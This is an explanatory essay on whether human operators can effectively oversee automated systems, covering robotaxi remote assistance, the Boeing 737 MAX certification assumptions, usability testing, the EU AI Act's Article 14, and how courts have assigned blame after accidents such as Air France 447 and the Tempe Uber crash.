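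Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* cites this staffing level as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting help. The figure does show that people are not driving the cars remotely, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars get help. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent could answer 120 in that hour, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but the staffing figure alone cannot establish that.

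According to the same page, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it leaves operators idle on quiet days and may still provide too few in a disaster. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a more flexible rule in its letter to Markey. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or makes fewer cars available. Having fewer cars in service limits requests for help before a queue forms, provided that the cars can leave the road unaided.

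### The first seconds after a collision

Remote staff cannot help with an event that ends before they look at the screen. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.

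The dragging lasted only seconds. An investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the first short video to reach the company showed the impact but not the dragging. Staff who watched it could easily have concluded that the car had stopped safely. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company later stopped operating.

A remote agent could have prevented the dragging only if the car had stayed still until someone confirmed that it was safe to move. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them more likely to stay still after a crash. But a car that waits after a minor bump blocks the road and adds to the queue of requests. Waymo's remote staff confirm collisions for its cars, but the cars are designed to pull over with or without that confirmation, so they depend heavily on detecting a person underneath.

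Passengers cannot take over the driving in Tesla's Cybercab, a small number of which entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards. In a crisis, the missing controls may matter more to firefighters than to passengers. During the San Francisco power cut, first responders manually moved stopped cars out of the way, which will be harder with a Cybercab.

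### Metros, ships and airliners

Driverless metros have worked this way for decades. Lille, in France, opened one in 1983, and many cities now run trains with no staff on board. Several conditions make this possible. The track is closed to other traffic, so a train meets few situations its designers did not foresee. A stopped train is usually safe, because the signalling system holds the trains behind it. Controllers see the whole line and can stop every train at once. Staff along the line can reach a train and drive it by hand.

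A single failure can still affect many trains on a metro at once. In July 2014 an electrician at the control centre of Vancouver's SkyTrain accidentally cut the power to the computers that ran the trains. The trains stopped, and some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. No trains collided, but the operator needed enough staff nearby to reach the passengers before they lost patience.

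Robotaxis have fewer of these advantages. They share the road with everyone else, and a stopped car may block an ambulance. Remote assistance works on ordinary days because most requests can wait a little and few arrive at the same time.

Supervisors of ships often have more time to respond. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote control, in which an operator on shore handles the vessel in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator steps in only when needed. Some supervisors watch the incoming data and decide when to take over, while others stand by until the system alerts them. Standing by lets one person cover more ships but depends on the system to detect its own problems, which the Royal Majesty's navigation equipment failed to do for more than 33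 hours.

A review of 100 studies found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Extra time therefore helps only if the operator can work out what is happening before taking control. The research relies heavily on simulations and prototypes, so there is little evidence yet on how one person would manage several large ships in ordinary service.

Airlines have considered a smaller change, in which one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other rested on board. The pilot would have only one aircraft to supervise but no colleague to catch mistakes. In 2025 the European aviation regulator, EASA, published a study of this idea and concluded that, with current cockpits, it could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included fatigue, the loss of cross-checking, and the difficulty of detecting that the lone pilot had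 fallen ill. A resting pilot who wakes to an emergency also needs time to become fully alert. Air France 447, with two pilots already in their seats, went from normal cruise to a deep stall in under two minutes.

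## How regulators test whether the operator can cope

EASA examined the idea of a lone pilot before any airline had tried it. Regulators similarly judge whether the operator can cope whenever they approve a machine whose safety depends partly on the person using it. In aviation, they have often assumed that trained pilots will recognise a fault and correct it within seconds. That assumption failed in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people.

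### How the pilot enters the calculation

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer lists the ways its systems could fail and rates each failure by its effect. The rating determines how rare the failure must be.

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, or less control | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, some serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
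| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A fault that would crash the aircraft if nobody responded may count as only "major" if the manufacturer expects the crew to correct it, because the only effect left is extra work for the crew. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first MAX crash, points out that the probability analysis leaves out human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain a failure.

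Suppose a fault occurs *r* times per flight hour and crews fail to correct it in a fraction *h* of cases. The accident rate is then *r* × *h*, and leaving out human error means setting *h* to zero.

The fault behind both crashes was a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing told KNKT of 25 stall warnings on 737s, most caused by this kind of fault, over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That makes *r* about 1 in 10 million. To keep the accident rate below 1 in a billion, crews could fail no more than once in 100 faults. Three MAX crews are known to have faced the fault in flight, and two crashed. If the true failure rate had been 1 in 100, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would have been about 1 in 3,400.

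### How one sensor could keep pushing the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and at a high angle of attack they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software to counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The company wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older aircraft that pilots could switch without simulator training, and it also had to meet a rule that the controls must not get lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall.

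MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up:

1. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the angle was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. When the angle fell, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. If a pilot used the thumb switches that adjust the stabiliser, MCAS stopped. If the angle still read high five seconds later, it started again.

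If the angle of attack really is high, it falls as the nose drops, and MCAS stops pushing. A faulty sensor can keep reading high whatever the aircraft does, and then each correction by the pilot allows another push. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2, the error grows by half a degree per cycle. After four cycles the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of position, and the fifth push drives it to its limit, because only 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement were available. Without any correction, two full pushes would reach the limit.

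Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On the 737, a switch under the cockpit floor normally stops the electric motor that moves the stabiliser if the pilot pulls against the movement. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues modelled this logic and classed the result as a mode problem. Pulling back stopped the autopilot's nose-down command but not MCAS's, and the pilot could not tell which of them was moving the stabiliser.

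### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the column. If necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off its electric motor with two cut-out switches. KNKT adds that Boeing, following FAA guidance, expected a response within three seconds. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, not only the MAX.

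Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would move it. The pilots felt the control column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and saw the nose drop. But the simulation left out the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause the movement. That reading also sets off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produces warnings that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagree. An airline crew would therefore have several problems to solve, starting before the stabiliser moved, whereas the test pilots had one clear problem.

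The tests also left out the most dangerous version of the failure. Boeing originally limited each MCAS movement to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after this change and left the rating at "major". According to KNKT, however, the simulated false activations never exceeded 0.6 degrees. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but decided they were no worse than a single one, because pilots would correct each in turn.

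Because the assumption about pilots led to a "major" rating, Boeing did not have to carry out the two formal analyses that trace how a single failure spreads and which failures combine to cause an accident. Either might have drawn attention to the single sensor, and they were the work most likely to reveal how much depended on pilots.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff, and Boeing did not update the main stabiliser safety document after raising the limit. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, an omission that later featured in a criminal case against Boeing.

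### Three crews with the same fault

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Error in the left sensor | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Information about MCAS | None | None | Written instructions |
| Cut-out switches | Used after 3 min 40 s | Not used | Used, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 people died | 157 people died |

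The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft, which had a sensor that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated. On the first flight, a third pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The crew took 12 activations to work out what to do. The captain then reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or the runaway stabiliser, so the engineers and the next crew did not learn of the worst symptoms.

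The captain of Lion Air 610 would have passed a test that timed only his first reaction, because he pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, well within the three seconds. But he did not use the thumb switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds, and he took eight seconds to use them the next time. KNKT thought this understandable, since he was already countering MCAS with the column.

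He then countered more than 20 activations while the stick shaker rattled continuously. The first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, probably because of stress, according to Barshi and colleagues. The crew lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. The flight could have landed safely if they had left the flaps down, but they had no reason to connect the flaps with the problem. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been adjusting the stabiliser. The first officer adjusted it too little, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the certification limit of 75.

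KNKT's report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Besides the design, they include the sensor's calibration and the incomplete reporting of the earlier flight.

By the time of the Ethiopian accident, pilots were supposed to know the remedy. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training. The crew discussed the cut-out switches after the second MCAS activation and appear to have used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric adjustments to the stabiliser, which suggests that someone had turned its motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

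Investigators disagree about how much to blame this crew. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia had left out evidence that an object, probably a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also argued that proper crew management under the existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. That may be true, but for certification it matters whether nearly every crew would recover the aircraft, not just whether a crew doing everything right could.

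### Redesigning the aircraft

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to revisit every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded movement of the controls, this time considering all the alerts the crew might receive. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for checking such assumptions, and standards for displays that show pilots which action to take first. A joint FAA-industry study had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how often people would make errors with a given design.

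The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It activates only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA approved the changes, along with new pilot training, in November 2020. These are strong remedies because they remove most of the need for a quick response, so they don't depend on finding out how fast pilots really respond.

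A faulty sensor could still set off a false stall warning. The 2020 certification law set a deadline for new airliners to have modern crew-alerting systems. In December 2022 Congress exempted the last two MAX models from that deadline, but required the whole MAX family to have an additional check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false warnings.

### Certification reform by 2026

That law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, tightened control over work delegated to manufacturers and directed the FAA to review its requirements on cockpit human factors (Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The FAA's acting head told senators in 2023 that the agency had implemented more than 60% of the law's requirements (AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform*).

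Several changes directly concern the pilot's role. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in November 2024, describes using airline pilots with varied experience in the evaluations that set training requirements. This improves on relying on test pilots, who know the aircraft unusually well. Independent experts now review important projects, including the Boeing 777X, and manufacturers have guidance on which design changes they must disclose.

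In August 2024 the FAA also issued a final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), that standardises the criteria for different aircraft systems, so that a hazard is less likely to be missed between one system and another. Its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on crew action and on justifying assumptions. But the rule applies to companies seeking approval for a design, as AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) explains. The NTSB had wanted manufacturers to reassess every aircraft already in service, which the rule does not require.

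Reform has been slowest in the area closest to the cause of the accidents. An advisory committee had urged the FAA to account for multiple failures and realistic crew skills in safety assessments, and the FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its existing rules and standards. A working group of manufacturers (GAMA, 2023) listed crew assumptions, response times and the choice of representative pilots among 12 topics that needed attention. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reports that the FAA then set a target of the end of 2025, seven years after the first crash, for revised guidance on pilots' reaction times.

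Even with better guidance, a simulator test cannot prove that crews are reliable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 crew in 100 would fail, a manufacturer would need about 300 crews to face the fault without a failure. Tests can expose a bad assumption cheaply, but if a design needs near-perfect pilots, changing it is usually more practical than proving that the pilots are good enough.

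### Infusion pumps: watching nurses use the finished device

Medical device regulators look more directly at ordinary users. In usability validation, people who resemble the eventual users carry out realistic tasks with the finished product while observers record their mistakes. The FDA's guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each main user group. China's regulator published its own guideline in 2024.

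Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed the Chinese guideline in *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump*. They trained 12 experienced nurses on a new pump, then watched them use it in a simulated intensive care unit. The nurses carried out 12 tasks, such as clamping the pump to a stand and dealing with an air bubble. The researchers counted 79 difficulties, 9 near-misses and 36 failures.

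Fifteen of the failures involved attaching accessories or the power supply, which the researchers considered low-risk. The other 21 fell into categories they rated high-risk. Nurses missed or did not resolve an alarm seven times, failed to start the infusion after programming it five times, and used the wrong mode once. Two more nearly used the wrong mode. Yet the nurses gave the pump 6.3 out of 7 for ease of use and thought they were unlikely to make programming errors. A manufacturer that relied on their opinions would have missed these problems.

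The two tasks designed to test alarms produced only one failure of any kind between them, so at least six of the seven alarm failures must have happened while nurses were doing other tasks. A test of one alarm in isolation would have missed most of the problem, as the MAX simulations did.

A test of this size often catches common mistakes but usually misses rare ones. A mistake that 1 nurse in 10 would make has a 72% chance of appearing at least once among 12 nurses, but a mistake that 1 in 100 would make has only an 11% chance. The laboratory was also quiet, with no other patients to interrupt the work, so nurses on real wards may make errors that did not appear in this test.

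### Nuclear control rooms: testing whole crews

The nuclear industry tests the crew, displays, alarms and procedures together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance for new control rooms calls for operating crews to work through normal running, equipment failures and accidents in a full-scale simulator. The applicant must set the pass criteria beforehand. The guidance also warns against testing with members of the design team or with crews chosen for their unusual skill.

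Of these methods, this is the closest to the testing the MAX needed, because a simulated fault sets off all its alarms at once and the crew must decide which ones matter. It is practical partly because a plant has a small, stable group of licensed operators. Its main weaknesses are that few crews take part and that they know something is about to go wrong, so they may respond quite differently from a crew in the fourth hour of an uneventful night shift.

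### Cars: no test before sale

US rules for partial driving automation are much less strict. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, none of which requires them to show that drivers can supervise a Level 2 system. The regulator can investigate a system, as it did with Tesla's warnings, and order a recall if the system proves defective, but by then the public has been driving the cars. The BlueCruise crashes exposed gaps in driver monitoring that a test before sale could have found.

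Countries that apply UN Regulation 171, including EU members, require approval of driver control assistance systems and check how the car detects and warns an inattentive driver. But it is easier to check that a warning sounds after a set number of seconds than to establish whether the driver will look up in time to see a stopped car.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

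The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the "digital omnibus" amendments, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the dates move to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, cars, ships or trains, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for them under existing transport laws.

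The main objection is that requiring people to oversee a system does not make them able to do it. In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system look safe. Knowing about automation bias also gives people little protection against it. In the Pakistan trial, planted errors misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI.

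Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it does more than order somebody to pay attention, because it places the duty first on the provider, who controls the design. A separate article requires organisations using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes close to the standard in *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), where meaningful human control requires both an understanding of how the system reaches decisions and a working means of intervening.

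The reply is convincing about who should bear the duty, but it does not explain how to tell whether the duty has been met. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require a trial with representative users. Green proposed requiring organisations to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. A provider of diagnostic software could supply that evidence by reporting how doctors handled planted test cases.

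## Who is held responsible after an accident

Regulators judge in advance whether an operator can cope. After an accident, other people decide what went wrong, who should pay and whether anyone deserves punishment. These decisions have different purposes and need different amounts of proof.

Safety investigators look for the causes of an accident to prevent similar ones. Under international aviation rules, apportioning blame is not part of their work, and US law keeps the NTSB's findings of probable cause out of civil trials. A civil court decides who compensates the victims. It usually needs to find only that fault is more likely than not, and in many places it can divide fault by percentage. A criminal court decides whether to punish. It needs much stronger proof and must find each defendant either guilty or not guilty.

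### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for failures of systems that the operator barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Madeleine Elish argues that pilots are blamed for accidents partly because of the rules. Automation does most of the flying, but US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, no component has malfunctioned, so the blame falls on the pilot alone.

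Elish's main examples are Three Mile Island, Air France 447 and the Uber crash in Tempe. She gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample, because plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the machine. Its faults emerged slowly, after months of inquiry, and the operator could not have known it had malfunctioned. The machine had also plainly failed to do what it was designed to do. She therefore expects operators to take the blame mostly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which the technology worked as designed.

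Elish's evidence on Three Mile Island supports her argument better for newspapers than for official findings. Headlines blamed human error. She also quotes the presidential commission's statement that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", but the commission made clear that it meant failures by the plant's managers, suppliers and regulator as well as its operators.

Elish wrote about public perceptions in the United States, not legal liability, though she expected those perceptions to influence formal decisions. Several courts have since dealt with accidents of this kind, including two of her examples.

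### Air France 447: acquittal, then conviction

French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019. An appeal court sent both companies to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted them of manslaughter on 17 April 2023.

The trial court did find negligence. Insurance Journal (2023) reports four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France, while Firstpost's *France* reports two by the airline. The judge held that a "probable causal link" between these acts and the crash was enough for compensation but not for a criminal conviction. The same court recognised the companies' civil liability, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026).

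A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can support both conclusions. Suppose that 5% of crews without proper training would crash after losing their airspeed readings, compared with 1% of trained crews, and that training makes no crew worse. Training would then have prevented four out of five crashes among untrained crews, so there is an 80% chance that any one of those crashes would not have happened with training. That easily meets a "more likely than not" standard but leaves substantial doubt.

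Prosecutors had asked the trial court to acquit both companies, but they appealed the acquittal and argued for conviction at the second trial in autumn 2025. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found both companies guilty of involuntary manslaughter over the 228 deaths and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The court's summary, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus:

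- The cockpit display did not explain the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident. Experts told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- Airbus kept the failure rated as "major" when it should have been "hazardous". The higher rating would have allowed the European regulator to order corrective action and ground the aircraft.
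- Airbus was slow to tell airlines what it knew about blocked airspeed probes.

It lists two failings by Air France. The airline had not trained crews properly for this failure and had not acted effectively on their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

The court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. In its view, the trial court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. Under French law, when a fault contributes indirectly to a death, ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company, but an individual must have committed a more serious fault.

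Air France and Airbus had blamed the crew for the 2009 crash, but an appeal court found the companies guilty of manslaughter. The court did not rule out piloting errors, though the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that nothing could be held against the pilots. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

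That goes further than the conviction required. The companies would still have been negligent if the pilots had made serious errors that their poor preparation excused. The evidence on causation is also mixed. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings had not followed the procedure either, so the weakness was not unique to this crew. But those crews landed safely, so it is less certain that better training would have changed the outcome here.

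Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and prosecutors' earlier submissions. Newsday (2026) reports that Air France regretted its conviction and also pointed to the earlier decisions in its favour. Its representative had told the court that the company could have given high-altitude training but sincerely believed it unnecessary. The sincerity of that belief is a weak defence to a charge of negligence, because negligence does not require bad faith.

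Airbus and Air France said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. If the court faults the judgment, there could be another full trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

In September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people. The crew had not switched on the anti-icing system, ice blocked pressure sensors, and engine power fell automatically. MyJoyOnline's *Families welcome guilty verdict over Mali crash that killed 116* reports that the court found negligent training had "certainly contributed". That reasoning may apply to other accidents. Swiftair received the maximum fine and had ten days to appeal. Spanish prosecutors had closed their own investigation without charging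 anyone.

### Tempe: a guilty plea, and no charge against Uber

In the Tempe case, Maricopa County's prosecutors passed the decision on charges to a neighbouring county because they had previously worked with Uber. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. She thought the collision video probably did not show the scene accurately.

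Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed that she had been watching a television show. They said the show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

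Both arguments have some merit. Nobody forced Vasquez to look down, but Uber had removed the car's other protections, so it had much more control than she did over how dangerous a distracted driver would be. Because of the plea, no jury weighed these facts. The case fits Elish's description well, though Vasquez was also at fault.

### Key Largo: a jury divides the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

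McGee settled with the victims' side. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. That was almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

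The plaintiffs said that the car should have had three more safeguards: a limit on the roads where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) replied that:

- McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.
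- Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and these safeguards were not customary in 2019.
- Braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and cause other crashes.

The third point is a good objection to one of the safeguards. The second point is a weaker objection to the other two safeguards, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver and a restriction to mapped highways. A system like that would not have operated on McGee's road, though it is harder to know whether he would then have watched the road himself.

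Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company does not deserve punishment if the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

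The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If so, his share of the fault does not excuse Tesla, because the company helped create his overconfidence. The appeal was still open on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness.

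### Boeing: charged with fraud

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, alleging that employees had misled the FAA about the 737 MAX's MCAS software. It did not charge the company with causing the deaths in the two crashes. Prosecutors agreed to postpone the case in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot.

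In 2024 the government decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the deal. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for further payments and safety commitments. The judge dismissed the case that November, so Boeing was not convicted.

Boeing accepted liability for compensation in the lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash and agreed not to blame the pilots, though the NTSB criticized them.

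### When the operator deserves the blame

On 10 March 2025 the cargo ship Solong ran into an anchored tanker, the Stena Immaculate, off the east coast of England. One of the Solong's crew died. The master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on watch. The ship was on autopilot, and the alarm that checks whether the watchkeeper is alert was switched off. The tanker had been visible on radar for more than half an hour.

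Motin told the jury that he tried to switch to manual steering shortly before the collision but pressed the wrong button. The jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Even if his account was true, a mode error in the last few minutes does not explain why he let the ship get so close. He had plenty of time, a working radar and the authority to call for help, so he was not taking the blame for a machine's failure that he had little power to prevent.

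Other operators have also had more control than the idea of a crumple zone suggests. The driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash was probably drunk. In a 2026 case in Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

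The main argument for holding operators responsible is deterrence. If the manufacturer always paid, a driver would have less reason to put the phone away or stay sober. Tesla's supporters also argue that manufacturers may abandon features that prevent accidents if they have to pay whenever somebody misuses them. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to design safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are plausible, and one verdict cannot show which is larger.

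Punishment can deter a choice, such as drinking before driving or disabling an alarm, but it is unlikely to deter a lapse. The pilots of Air France 447 already knew their lives depended on recovering the aircraft, and a threat of prison would not have helped them understand the stall warning. Punishing honest mistakes can also discourage people from reporting them, which is why pilots who report unintentional violations to NASA's confidential system get limited protection from penalties.

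A court can find a driver reckless and still consider whether the manufacturer should have expected that recklessness and designed for it, as the Miami jury did.

### How well the crumple zone fits

| Accident | Operator | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Pleaded guilty to endangerment | Not charged |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Settled; 67% of the fault | 33% of the fault and $243 million; appeal pending |
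| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Crews died | Fraud charge dismissed after large payments |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Crew died | Both companies acquitted, then convicted; further appeals announced |
| Solong, 2025 | Six years in prison | Not on trial |

Operators are not always blamed. In the criminal cases, though, prosecutors won convictions against operators who had survived, and they pursued companies where the crew had died. In a California case from 2019, similar to the one in Tempe, prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case of its kind.

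These are prominent accidents from several legal systems, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame. Apart from the fact that nobody can prosecute the dead, a plausible reason for the pattern is the difficulty of proof. It is much easier to prove that one person was looking at a phone than to prove that a training policy or a hazard rating, chosen years earlier by many people, caused a particular death. Requiring strong proof protects defendants, but it also directs punishment towards the person nearest the accident, even when newspapers and jurors have no bias against that person.

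### Experiments on blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's account of public opinion. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

In accidents with partial automation, the car has usually failed to detect something and the driver has failed to look. If jurors also blame the driver more in these cases, manufacturers will tend to benefit. However, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged automation more harshly than a human driver for causing an equivalent crash. The results probably depend on how researchers describe the accident, and short descriptions leave out the weeks of testimony jurors hear about marketing and rejected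 safeguards.

The same problem arises in medicine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the software did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No software in use | 56% | 65% |
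| Also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| Flagged it | 73% | 79% |

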